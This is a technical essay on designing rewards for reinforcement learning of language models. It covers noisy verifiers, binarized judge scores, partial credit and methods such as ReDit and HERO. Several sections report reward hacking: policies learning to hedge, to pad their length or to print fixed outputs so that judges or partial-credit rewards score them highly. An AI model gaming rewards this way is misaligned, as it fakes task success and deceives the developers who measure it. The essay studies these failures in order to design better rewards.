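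Real errors probably fall somewhere between independent and shared. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement of answer checkers in which errors on eight responses to the same prompt had an intraclass correlation of 0.53. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means the checker errs on all eight responses or none. The shared difficulty of a prompt may explain part of this correlation. Another proposal is to imitate this pattern by having each response follow either a flip decision shared by its group, with probability 0.73, or its own decision. Two responses then both follow the shared decision 53% of the time, so their flips have a correlation of 0.53.

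### Models differ in how much noise they tolerate

Even when rates and units match exactly, the noise may affect different models differently. When Lv and colleagues repeated their experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0 with rewards reversed on 30% of questions. J was 0.4, so Rad and colleagues' equation predicts slower learning, not collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's weak reasoning. In another experiment, cited by Gupta and Joshi, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, although part of the loss may have come from training without clipping, which limits the size of each update.

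Lv and colleagues also trained the Qwen model with a reward that never checked the answer and only counted phrases such as "we know that" and "let me check". The model reached 70.21% on MATH-500, close to its result with correct rewards, before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. A model that improves this much without any check on its answers is poorly suited to measuring the value of an accurate check. If a noisy outcome arm and a clean one end with similar accuracy in such a model, the reason may be that most of the improvement did not depend on the verdicts.

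Instead of flipping verdicts, which sets the error rates directly, an experimenter can use verifiers that differ in accuracy. Lv and colleagues tried this on open-ended questions with three reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate. The policies trained with the first two performed about equally well, and the policy trained with the third was clearly worse. But the variance of the scores fell along with accuracy, from 0.194 to 0.116 to 0.067, and they say they could not separate the two effects.

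Plesner and colleagues found a similar limit when they replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. The policy's best score was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.900 with the real tests. With the smaller judge, the training reward kept rising while the score on the real tests fell, as would be expected if the policy were gaming the judge. They did not train a policy with random flips at that judge's false positive and false negative rates, so the result doesn't show how much of the damage those error rates alone would have caused. A policy can learn to trigger a judge's errors but can't influence random flips, so the amount of gaming may differ even when the error rates match.

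### Correcting the judge instead

An experimenter can try to remove the effect of noise from the judge arm instead of adding noise to the outcome arm. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two ways to do this. It models the verifier as a noisy channel that sometimes flips the true reward, 0 or 1, with a fixed FPR and FNR.

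Their backward correction works on the reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

With the judge's rates of 0.20 and 0.15, a pass becomes a reward of about 1.23 and a fail becomes about −0.31. A correct response, which passes 85% of the time, then has an average reward of exactly 1, and a wrong one has an average of 0. However, dividing by J = 0.65 multiplies the reward's variance by about 2.4, and this factor grows quickly as J approaches 0.

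The forward correction replaces the reward with a weight of FNR for a pass and FNR − 1 for a fail, which are 0.15 and −0.85 in the example. The average weight is 0 for correct responses and −0.65 for wrong ones, so the expected update has the same direction as with a perfect verifier and is J times as large. This version needs neither the division nor the FPR. Cai and colleagues estimate the FNR during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the rule-based checker's rejections and counting how many it overturns.

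Neither correction works if applied to the rewards before GRPO normalizes them. The backward correction subtracts one constant and divides by another, and GRPO's own subtraction and division cancel both steps. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after normalization, in place of the usual advantages. In their mathematics experiments, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training without noise. The forward correction was more stable when noise was heavy.

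Correcting the judge arm works in the opposite direction from corrupting the outcome arm. The flips multiply the outcome reward's average signal by 0.722 to bring it down to the judge's level, while the backward correction divides the judge's average signal by J to bring it up to the level of an error-free reward. In the invented table, corruption targets the direct effect of 6 points, and correction targets the direct effect of 3 points.

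Correcting the judge's scores is only roughly the reverse of adding noise to the outcome reward, because correction restores only the average. Flipping outcome labels gives the outcome reward the judge's two error rates and can give it the same variance. A corrected judge still makes all its errors, and a model can still learn to exploit those that depend on what it writes. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas leave some bias when error rates vary between responses. Correction also changes how the judge arm computes its advantages, so a fair comparison would apply the same formula to the outcome arm, with that arm's own error rates of 0 and 0.10.

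Corruption and correction both assume that the judge gives a pass-or-fail verdict. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 has no FPR or FNR until the experimenter chooses a passing score, and that choice determines both rates.

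## Turning the judge's scores into pass or fail

Setting a passing score converts the judge's scores to the same two rewards the outcome checker gives, 0 and 1. The two arms then have the same scale and number of grades, and the experimenter can reproduce the judge's error rates in the outcome arm by flipping some of its rewards. A separate argument for coarser scores is that a fine scale may itself make a judge easier to game.

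### Paying for differences that don't matter

If two responses are equally good, any difference between their scores is an error, and training rewards the higher-scoring one anyway. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call this fault oversensitivity. They measure it by comparing pairs of responses to the same prompt:

- Discriminative ability is the probability that the better response scores higher by more than a tolerance, ε.
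- Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses have scores within ε of each other.

Standard tests of reward models mostly measure discriminative ability, because they assume that one response in each comparison is the best. But many questions have several equally good answers. For example, Viswanathan and colleagues asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, and any of that year's singles or doubles champions would be correct. The table shows the scores from Skywork V1, a popular reward model, for seven of the eight answers they tried.

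| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 |

With a tolerance of 3 points, discriminative ability over all eight answers was 83.3%, but specificity was only 25%. Djokovic and Cabal are both correct answers and Sock is a wrong one, yet Djokovic's lead over Cabal is about four times Cabal's lead over Sock. A model trained on these scores would learn more about which winner to name than about avoiding wrong answers. A passing score of −17 would remove most of the problem. Four of the five correct answers in the table would get a 1, while the fifth, Farah, and the two wrong answers would get a 0.

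Other reward models are similar to Skywork V1 in this respect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that length, sycophancy and overconfidence still affected their scores. The reward models also favored the styles of particular language models.

### What a well-placed threshold can do

Viswanathan and colleagues prove that a threshold can do better than the raw score, using a simple model of a judge:

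score = s × u + d + η

Here u is the response's true quality (1 or 0), s is the gap between the average scores of good and bad responses, d is a constant, and η is an error. They call η noise but treat it as a fixed property of the response that a policy can learn, so it corresponds to the bias term in Wang and colleagues' equation. They assume that η is equally likely to take any value between −s/2 and s/2, so every good response scores at least as high as every bad one.

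If ε is measured in units of s, the raw score has the following properties:

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε)

With no tolerance, the raw score always ranks a good response above a bad one but never gives two good responses the same score, so discriminative ability is 1, specificity is 0, and their average is 1/2. A larger tolerance ε lowers discriminative ability and raises specificity. The average peaks at 5/6 when ε = 2/3, where the two measures are 7/9 and 8/9. A threshold halfway between the average scores of the good and bad responses gives every good response a 1 and every bad one a 0, so both measures equal 1.

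The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the scores of good and bad responses don't overlap. Under that assumption, the threshold turns the judge into an error-free checker, which few experimenters have. The proof also shows only that a good threshold exists, and finding it requires knowing where the two groups of scores lie.

Viswanathan and colleagues then allow the scores to overlap by assuming normally distributed errors. The halfway threshold still has a higher average of the two measures than the raw score at every tolerance below 1, but the difference can be small. When the gap between the groups equals the standard deviation within each group, their formulas give the threshold an average of 0.53, while the raw score's average rises from 0.38 with no tolerance to 0.51 as the tolerance approaches 1.

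In the same example, the threshold removes more than half of the wrong rankings but also more than a third of the correct ones. When one response is good and the other bad, the raw score ranks them correctly 76% of the time and wrongly 24%. After the threshold, the good response wins 48% of the time, the bad one wins 10%, and 43% are ties. Applying the threshold raises an average that gives specificity half the weight, but an experimenter who cares mainly about how fast a model learns might not consider it an improvement.

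### Training on coarser scores

In practice, nobody knows where the good threshold lies, so Viswanathan and colleagues group scores without one. They run the reward model four times on each response with dropout, which randomly switches off 2% of the network's units. The spread of the four scores shows how uncertain the model is. They use this to estimate the probability that two responses' scores are within a chosen distance of each other, and put responses in the same cluster only if that probability is high for every pair. The lowest-scoring cluster gets the smallest whole number as its reward, the next gets one more, and so on.

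A group of responses can have one cluster, two or more, so the clusters are not a pass-or-fail reward. As a baseline, the paper also tries a pass-or-fail rule that passes every response scoring above the median for its prompt. The table compares the methods on a benchmark of questions with several correct answers. The tolerance is 10% of the spread of scores for each prompt, and each figure is the average of discriminative ability and specificity.

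| Reward model | Raw scores | Cut at the median | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 70.8 | 64.0 | 74.9 |
| Skywork V2 | 71.7 | 63.7 | 73.2 |
| GRM | 69.2 | 62.9 | 80.6 |
| ArmoRM | 64.4 | 62.2 | 70.7 |

The case for a well-placed threshold doesn't justify cutting at the median, which did worse than the raw scores for all four reward models. The median cut raised specificity from between 35% and 45% to about 60%, but lowered discriminative ability from above 93% to about 67%. It passes half of the responses however many are correct, so if only one of eight responses is correct, at least three wrong ones pass.

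To test whether coarser scores reduce gaming, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw, a preference for hedging words such as "possibly". They sorted responses to prompts with checkable instructions by whether each response followed the instructions and whether it hedged. Most of the training pairs taught the reward model to prefer responses that followed the instructions. The rest, either 10% or 20%, contained two equally correct responses and taught it to prefer the hedged one. The team then trained policies on each reward model's raw scores and on its clusters, with three runs for each setting.

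With raw scores from the 20% model, the policy learned to hedge heavily, and its ability to follow instructions first improved and then declined. One policy said the answer to a riddle was a casino, "possibly a nightclub or a bar", and kept adding qualifications as training went on. With clusters, the policy hedged less and kept following instructions. Even the 10% model's raw scores did some damage. Clipping extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked well with the 10% model but failed badly with the 20% model.

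They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the four real reward models, using two strengths of KL penalty and three random seeds. Half of the 60,000 prompts came from mathematics and instruction-following datasets, and half from real conversations with a chatbot. They tested the trained models on IFEval (instruction following), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and MATH (competition mathematics problems). Clusters did better than raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the paper reports no significantly worse results in the other 14. The table gives the percentage of MATH problems solved, with standard deviations. The model solved 47.2% before this training.

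| Reward model | KL penalty | Raw scores | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | Low | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| Skywork V2 | Low | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 |
| GRM | Low | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
| ArmoRM | Low | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 |
| Skywork V1 | High | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | High | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | High | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | High | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

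On MATH, clusters mostly limited the damage from bad reward models. The three largest gains came where training on raw scores had left the model well below its starting accuracy, and in all three cases the model trained on clusters also finished below it. The count of 24 also overstates how well clusters did. With Skywork V2 and a high KL penalty, accuracy fell by 18 points on average because one run began answering the examples in the prompt instead of the question. That run made the standard deviation so large that the fall doesn't count as significant.

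In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared two grades with a continuous score more directly, while training a 32-billion-parameter chatbot for emotional conversation. One of their reward models, a fine-tuned WorldPM-72B, agreed with 98% of the preferences in a test set. When they used its raw scores in training, responses quickly grew to the maximum length regardless of their content. They also had it compare each response with a reference answer, and rewarded the chatbot either with the estimated probability that its response was better or with a plain verdict on whether it was. The plain verdict delayed the start of gaming, which they show on a graph without stating the length of the delay. They suggest that a plain verdict is harder to exploit because it leaves out small differences in the score.

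Slower learning could also explain these results, because clusters and verdicts create ties, which leave fewer informative groups. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that coarser rewards may slow learning. Neither team trained a model on an outcome reward for comparison, so the results concern the effect of density, not grounding.

### Binary judges that models gamed anyway

Limiting a judge to pass or fail doesn't stop a model from exploiting errors that are easy to trigger, as Zhao and colleagues found with their yes-or-no judge. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with a second reward, which was 1 if a judge rated a reply as more likely to come from a person than from a machine, and 0 otherwise. When they prompted a general-purpose language model to act as the judge, the reward kept rising while the replies became strange.

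They then trained two judges of their own, each of which gave two grades. The first made this decision from the reply alone. It was right on 90.8% of a test set and 90.6% of a set of difficult examples that other judges had graded wrongly. The policy still gamed it by writing replies that sounded natural but didn't follow from the conversation. The second judge was also given the conversation. It was right on 89.5% of the test set and only 31.3% of the difficult examples, but it was harder to game in training.

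### Choosing the passing score

To see how much the passing score matters, suppose the judge's scores average 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and 30% of responses are correct. An outcome checker with no errors would pass that 30%. The table gives calculated results for four ways of choosing the passing score.

| Rule for choosing the cut | Cut | Responses passed | FPR | FNR | J |
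|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 0.29 | 50% | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Highest J | 0.50 | 42% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Same pass rate as the outcome reward | 0.87 | 30% | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Highest accuracy | 1.35 | 17% | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

The cut with the highest accuracy rejects almost two-thirds of the correct responses and has the lowest J in the table. Most responses in this example are wrong, so a strict judge can be accurate by failing nearly all of them. Developers often tune judges for agreement with human labels, which can lead them to choose this cut.

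A cut at 0.87 has a J almost as high as the best possible and gives the judge the same pass rate as the outcome reward. But a single cut can match only one quantity, and the judge still has an FPR of 0.19 and an FNR of 0.45, while both rates are zero for the checker. To match these error rates, the experimenter has to flip 19% of the checker's 0s and 45% of its 1s.

Those flips leave the checker's pass rate at 30%, because they turn about as many 1s into 0s as 0s into 1s. They therefore avoid the problem with the earlier flip recipe, which greatly increased the share of informative groups. If errors are independent, about 94% of groups of eight are informative in the original outcome arm, the flipped outcome arm and the binarized judge arm. Adding the flips multiplies the average advantage of a correct response over a wrong one by exactly J, so the two outcome arms differ only in their errors.

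The match holds only for prompts on which the model succeeds 30% of the time. If it succeeds 5% of the time, the same cut passes 21% of responses, and 85% of groups are informative in the judge arm, compared with 34% under an error-free checker. Raising the cut to 1.74 for that prompt would lower the pass rate to 5%, but J would fall to 0.19. The experimenter would also have to know the success rate on each prompt. If that rate came from checking results, the judge's reward would depend partly on outcomes, and the judge arm would no longer test a judge without grounding. It is safer to choose one cut before training, using a separate sample of responses, and to use flips to match the error rates it produces.

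Keeping the cut fixed also makes gaming easier to see. If the model learns a habit that adds 1 point to every response's score without improving the response, the fixed cut at 0.87 passes 55% of wrong responses instead of 19%, and the average training reward rises from 0.30 to 0.65. A cut that always passes the top 30% would keep the average at 0.30, so the average wouldn't reveal the gaming. The model could still learn the habit, because responses with it would beat responses without it while it was spreading.

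In this example, binarizing the scores weakens the incentive to game the judge only a little more than it weakens the incentive to be correct. In very large groups, a correct response's average advantage over a wrong one falls by about 14%, from 0.91 with raw scores to 0.78 with the cut at 0.87. The average advantage gained from a habit that adds 0.1 points to a response's score falls by about 24%, from 0.091 to 0.069. This second drop would be much larger if few scores lay near the cut, because most small changes in score would then not change the verdict.

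How well flips can imitate the binarized judge depends on why the scores within each group vary. If the judge gives the same response different scores on repeated runs, binarizing turns that noise into random errors, which flips imitate well. Averaging four independent scores before applying the cut can reduce these errors, and would raise the highest J from 0.38 to 0.68 if all the spread were noise. If the spread comes from the judge's biases about length or style, the errors are systematic and flips are a poor match.

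With rubrics, the experimenter also has to decide what to binarize. If a judge marks seven criteria as met or not met, and the reward is the fraction met, the reward can still take eight values. To match an outcome reward with two values, the experimenter has to apply a pass/fail threshold to the total score.

### What pass-or-fail verdicts hide

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, argues against collapsing grades in this way. He treats each verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. If all the scores move proportionally toward or away from the cutoff without crossing it, no verdict changes. Suppose a judge passes responses that score above 6, and four responses score 3, 5, 7 and 9. If every score moves halfway toward 6, they become 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5. The gaps between the scores have halved, but the same two responses pass.

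The pass rate can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on how many standard deviations separate the average score from the cutoff. If scores are normally distributed and 30% exceed 6, the average could be 5 with a standard deviation of about 1.9, or 5.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.95. A second cutoff at 4 distinguishes the two, because about 30% of responses fall below it in the first case and only 6% in the second. Cole proves that, for normally distributed scores, two fixed cutoffs always rule out such a stretch, even when a judge scores many criteria at once. He therefore recommends at least three grades, such as 0 for an unmet criterion, 0.5 for a partly met one and 1 for a fully met one.

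He tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. A 27-billion-parameter judge graded the model's responses on seven criteria for MATH-500 problems and seven for SciBench, a set of college science problems. He fitted his statistical model to 8,192 early responses from each dataset, then constructed 14 cases by stretching the scores for one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. The distribution of pass-or-fail verdicts stayed the same in all 14 cases, while the distribution of three-grade verdicts changed in every one. A test with 1,024 responses detected each of these changes at least 96.5% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. But he gave the test the exact distributions before and after the change, which a developer would have to estimate, so its success rate is an upper limit.

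A third grade doesn't expose every change. In another construction, Cole compared a policy that had improved with one that had got worse but had learned a style that judges reward. The style raised its score on each criterion in proportion to how strongly that criterion tracked overall quality, as flattery might if a judge mistook it for competence. The two policies differed by 18.25 percentage points in implied accuracy, but they earned the same reward, and each of the 2,187 possible combinations of grades was as common for one as for the other. Even a continuous score would not distinguish them. The gap is a reason to check a judge against outside evidence, but not a reason to prefer three grades over two.

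Cole built all of these cases by altering scores or fitted distributions, and he did not find one in ordinary training. Ten training runs that rewarded presentation over soundness all changed the verdicts in ways that his model of genuine improvement couldn't explain. He also searched four times for responses that would lower accuracy without showing up in the verdicts, and all four searches failed. One selection raised the reward by 3.07 points and lowered accuracy by 4.40, but it didn't meet the search's criteria, which included an accuracy loss of at least 5 points.

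The statistical model fit MATH-500 and SciBench only roughly and failed on a set of medical questions. It also assumes that the judge's cutoffs stay fixed, but the estimated cutoffs drifted during training by more than sampling error could explain. No human graders checked the judge, and Cole did not test judges with continuous scores.

### Training on verdicts and logging scores

The two papers give different advice because they have different concerns. Viswanathan and colleagues recommend making a judge's scores coarser because they are concerned with which differences a policy should be rewarded for, while Cole recommends keeping the scores fine so that an observer can detect changes. A stretch that changes no verdict also changes no reward, so training on verdicts gives the model no incentive to produce it. It could still happen as a side effect, for example if good responses get worse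 because they earn no extra reward for being better than a pass.

The two papers' recommendations for training are also closer than their titles suggest, since neither recommends strict pass or fail. Clustering allows as many levels as the scores seem to support, and Cole would give a partly met criterion a reward of 0.5. The papers disagree most about continuous scores. In Cole's theory, a continuous scale hides no more than a three-grade scale does, but the training runs by Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a continuous scale more easily.

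An experimenter may be able to satisfy both by training on the binary verdict and logging the raw score behind it. This is an inference from the two papers, neither of which tested it. The change in the four-response example would appear in the log, because the average score of the passing responses would fall from 8 to 7 while the pass rate stayed at 50%. Logging takes almost no extra work when the judge already produces a score. A judge that only replies yes or no would need a new prompt that asks for scores, which could alter its error rates.

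Logging would not prevent the responses from getting worse or reveal a style that imitates improvement on every criterion. To detect such a style, the experimenter needs the oracle reward, which a two-arm experiment already includes. A reward of 0.5 for partly met criteria would give the model some reason to improve responses that can't yet pass, but it would also reward responses that only look closer to a pass, and it would give the judge arm more grades of reward than the outcome arm. The experimenter would then have to add grades to the outcome reward to keep the arms matched.

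## Giving the outcome reward more grades or more frequent signal

An experimenter can also leave the judge's scores unchanged and make the outcome reward equally dense. In programming, this usually means rewarding the share of tests a program passes, as Plesner and colleagues did, instead of rewarding only programs that pass every test. With ten tests, the reward has eleven possible values, so eight programs that each fail at least one test will often get different scores.

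*Beyond Binary* (2026) argues for this kind of partial credit. A reward for passing every test depends on whether the code works, but it is very sparse. A learned reward model gives a denser signal, but it can be misaligned and needs extra compute. Rewarding partial success gives a dense signal that still comes from running the code. In a two-arm experiment, it narrows the gap between the arms in both sparsity and density, and the added signal is still about the outcome.

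A program's pass rate may not reflect how close it is to being correct. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) warns that pass rates can favor shortcuts, such as brute force or code fitted to the tests, over nearly correct programs that need a small fix. Suppose a problem asks whether a number is prime, and eight of the ten test numbers are not. A program that always prints "no" scores 0.8, while one with the right logic that prints "true" and "false" instead of "yes" and "no" scores 0.

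### Models that farmed partial credit

The main objection to partial credit is that it creates a new proxy, which a model can raise without solving more problems. For example, *Agnostics* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve programming problems in Lua. A program that passed every test earned 1, and a program that ran without an error but printed the wrong output earned 0.2.

The partial reward rose faster than the full reward. The models often announced a "draft" answer and then wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". They solved fewer problems than a comparison model on two Lua benchmarks, and the gap was especially large on held-out problems from the training source. According to the paper, the comparison model was trained on Fortran. If that isn't a mistake, the models differed in training language as well as reward, though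 training on Fortran should have put the comparison model at a disadvantage in Lua.

The reward in this training depended only on what happened when the code ran, with no judge involved, and the model still gamed it. Grounding alone therefore doesn't prevent gaming when the reward gives credit for unwanted results.

Making the partial reward smaller may not help under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight programs crash and the eighth runs but prints the wrong output, the eighth gets an advantage of about +2.65, even with a partial reward of 0.02. A lone correct answer among eight gets the same advantage. The incentive nearly disappears once a group contains a correct program. In a group with one correct program, four that run but fail and three that crash, the four that run but fail get an advantage of about −0.08. Partial credit is therefore easiest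 to exploit on problems the model can't yet solve, which are also where a binary reward most needs supplementing.

Some published scales give larger partial rewards. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 for code that runs without an error and 0.6 for code that prints anything, then adds up to 0.4 more in proportion to the share of tests passed. The scale addresses the problem that many of the model's programs crashed or printed nothing. But a program that only prints "0" gets at least 0.6, three times the partial reward that the Lua models exploited.

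Other developers avoid partial credit. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, an outcome-focused reward keeps DeepCoder from learning to print memorized answers to public tests.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar failure in a model that answers questions by searching. The reward used F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. F1 stayed at 0.50 while the share of answers that matched the reference exactly fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The cause is uncertain, because the book attributes the failure to F1 in one chapter and to a weighted sum of several rewards in another.

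Verma considers partial credit safest when the graded quantity is itself the goal. If the task is to draw a box around an object in a picture, the overlap between the drawn box and the true one measures success directly, so every increase is an improvement. Few tasks in mathematics or programming have such a measure.

Verma also recommends gating the extra rewards so that a model gets them only when its answer is right. But if every answer in a group is wrong, the gate removes all the extra rewards, and the reward becomes sparse again. He therefore advises against a strict gate until the model succeeds at least some of the time.

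### Whether continuous rewards work better

Despite these warnings, Verma generally advises making rewards continuous wherever possible. In one of his runs, he trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics with a binary reward and eight attempts per problem. On about 70% of the steps, every attempt failed, so the model learned nothing from those steps. He recommends a graded reward, which can still give different scores to different wrong attempts.

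Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with their chatbot, where a binary verdict delayed gaming compared with a continuous score. The two claims differ because they concern different problems. Verma wanted to restore a signal when a program's verdicts no longer gave any, while the reward model that Zhang and colleagues used already separated nearly all responses, so finer grades mostly gave the chatbot more to exploit. Verma accepts that a continuous reward replaces a lack of signal with a risk of gaming, and says a binary reward is fine when the model already succeeds sometimes.

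He changed his search model's reward from exact match to F1 and made two changes to the training algorithm at the same time. The run became more stable after all three changes, so we can't tell how much the grades themselves helped.

Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, compared the two kinds of reward with the other settings fixed. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems, for 200 steps with four responses per prompt. The hard reward gave 1 for an exactly correct answer and a small bonus for using the required layout, with a maximum of 1. The continuous reward was a weighted sum of four parts:

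- how close the answer was to the correct number
- how probable the model found its own text
- signs of reasoning, such as length, step words and mathematical symbols
- whether the working agreed with the final answer

Two hybrid rewards started as one kind and changed gradually into the other between steps 50 and 150.

| Reward | Accuracy on 100 test problems | Average training reward |
|---|---|---|
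| Hard | 40% | 0.287 |
| Continuous | 28% | 0.589 |
| Continuous, then hard | 33% | 0.588 |
| Hard, then continuous | 33% | 0.589 |

The abstract says that the hybrids converged faster and trained more stably than either pure reward, but the results don't support this. Both hybrids were less accurate than the hard reward, all four runs reached their best accuracy by step 4 or 5, and the continuous reward had the best stability score.

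The result is weak evidence against continuous rewards in general. Each reward had only one run, and on 100 problems a gap of 12 points is only about 1.8 standard errors (treating the two sets of answers as independent). The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of density, because three of the four parts measured something other than the outcome. Sahoo found that the model quickly raised easy parts, such as the probability of its own text, while correctness hardly improved.

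Even the part that measured closeness was a poor guide to partial success. When the correct answer is 42, its formula gives an answer of 41 at least 97% of the credit for a correct answer. Such a near miss may come from a small slip or from completely wrong reasoning, and the reward can't distinguish the two.

### Choosing prompts and resampling groups

An experimenter can make the outcome reward's signal more frequent while still using only two grades. The simplest way is to train both arms on prompts the model solves some of the time, as Verma recommends. With success rates between 20% and 80% and an error-free checker, at least 83% of groups of eight are informative. The extra informative groups each contain both correct and wrong responses, so the variation they add carries information about the outcome.

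The match gets worse as the model improves, because only 34% of groups are informative once the model solves a prompt 95% of the time. The experimenter therefore has to choose new prompts during training and give both arms the same ones.

Choosing prompts can also remove the gaming that the experiment is meant to measure. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on the scores of a mathematics reward model, using sets of problems sorted by whether a generated solution had passed a rule-based checker. On problems whose solutions had passed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose to about 80% and stayed there. On problems whose solutions had failed, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps, but accuracy fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and close to zero by step 150.

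Tao and colleagues attribute the collapse to answers that are hard to verify, but the second set was probably also harder to solve, since a solution can fail a check because it is wrong. An experimenter who kept only prompts that the model often solves might find little gaming in the judge arm and wrongly conclude that grounding makes no difference.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, selects groups during training instead. It discards every group whose responses all have the same reward and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Every group in the outcome arm's batches is then informative, and the added signal again comes from real successes and failures. However, the trainer has to generate about three groups for each one it keeps at a success rate of 5%, and about thirteen at 1%.

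This equalizes the number of informative groups but not the prompts they come from. Suppose the model solves half of the prompts 5% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. After filtering, only about 25% of the outcome arm's groups come from the harder half, compared with about 50% in the judge arm, where the filter discards almost nothing. One remedy, again a proposal, is to record which prompts the outcome arm keeps and train the judge arm on the same prompts in the same order.

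Filtering also distorts the training reward. On prompts with a 5% success rate, about 15% of the responses in the groups that DAPO keeps are correct. To measure gaming, the experimenter should therefore compare the training reward with the oracle reward on all generated groups, before filtering.

### Adding random noise to a binary reward

*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) breaks ties more simply, by adding a small random number to every reward before GRPO calculates the advantages. These numbers average zero and, in most of the paper's experiments, have a standard deviation of about 0.03. Two wrong answers might then get 0.02 and −0.04 instead of both getting 0. The table gives test accuracy for 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. Geometry3K is a set of geometry problems with diagrams.

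| | GSM8K | MATH | Geometry3K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.91% | 39% | 40.43% |
| GRPO | 89.07% | 48.01% | 43.10% |
| GRPO with normally distributed noise | 90.76% | 52.55% | 44.67% |
| GRPO with uniform noise | 90.46% | 51.96% | 44.36% |

After about 1,000 steps, the runs with noise were already more accurate than ordinary GRPO after 9,000. Noise also raised final GSM8K accuracy by 1.6 to 1.8 points with three other algorithms, including DAPO. Because earlier work had found that even random rewards can improve Qwen models, Wei and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment with four Llama and Mistral-family models, and noise helped those too. Adding noise to a reward model's continuous scores made no visible difference, as one would expect if noise works by breaking ties.

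The noise contains no information about the outcome. In a group of eight wrong answers, it makes GRPO reinforce some and discourage others at random. These updates are as large as real ones because GRPO divides the noise by its own standard deviation. At a success rate of 5%, the share of groups with unequal rewards rises from 34% to 100%, but the answers in each added group are all wrong or, very rarely, all correct.

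Wei and colleagues prove that the noise leaves the average update unchanged for an objective without GRPO's normalization. They credit the gains to steadier gradients and more exploration. The arithmetic of GRPO doesn't fully explain their results. Noise five times smaller should have almost the same effect, since its size cancels out in unanimous groups and is negligible in mixed ones, yet they found it had little benefit. Variation between runs is one possible explanation. Noise ten times larger made the model worse, which is less surprising because it is almost as large as the real differences within a mixed group.

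Adding noise to the outcome reward can make rewards within a group differ as often as they do under a judge, but it doesn't equalize what the model learns from those differences. A judge that favors long answers consistently pushes the model toward longer answers, while the random pushes from noise tend to cancel. This makes an outcome arm with added noise a useful control, though this is a proposal, since Wei and colleagues did not study gaming. If the judge arm shows gaming and this arm doesn't, the number of groups with unequal rewards can't explain the difference by itself.

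### Using the judge to grade within pass and fail

Tao and colleagues fill in the missing grades with the reward model's scores. Their method, HERO, separates the responses in a group into those that pass the rule-based checker and those that fail, then rescales the reward model's scores within each set. When the training problems are easy to check, failing responses get scores between −0.05 and 0.05 and passing ones between 0.95 and 1.05. For the other training problems, both ranges are twice as wide. A failing response can't end up with a higher score than a passing one, even if the reward model scored it higher.

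They compared this with training on the reward model or the checker alone, starting from the same 4-billion-parameter model each time. The table gives average accuracy on four test sets whose answers are easy to check and two whose answers are hard to check. For the latter two, GPT-4o compared the model's answers with references. Before this training, the model scored 48.2% on the easy-to-check sets and 47.1% on the hard-to-check ones.

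| Training problems | Test sets | Reward model | Checker | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the checker | Easy to check | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Passed the checker | Hard to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Failed the checker | Easy to check | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Failed the checker | Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Half of each | Easy to check | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Half of each | Hard to check | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

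HERO was the most accurate in every row. The checker alone did worst on problems whose solutions had failed, where many groups got only zeros. The reward model's 55.1% on the same problems presumably comes from a checkpoint saved before the collapse described earlier.

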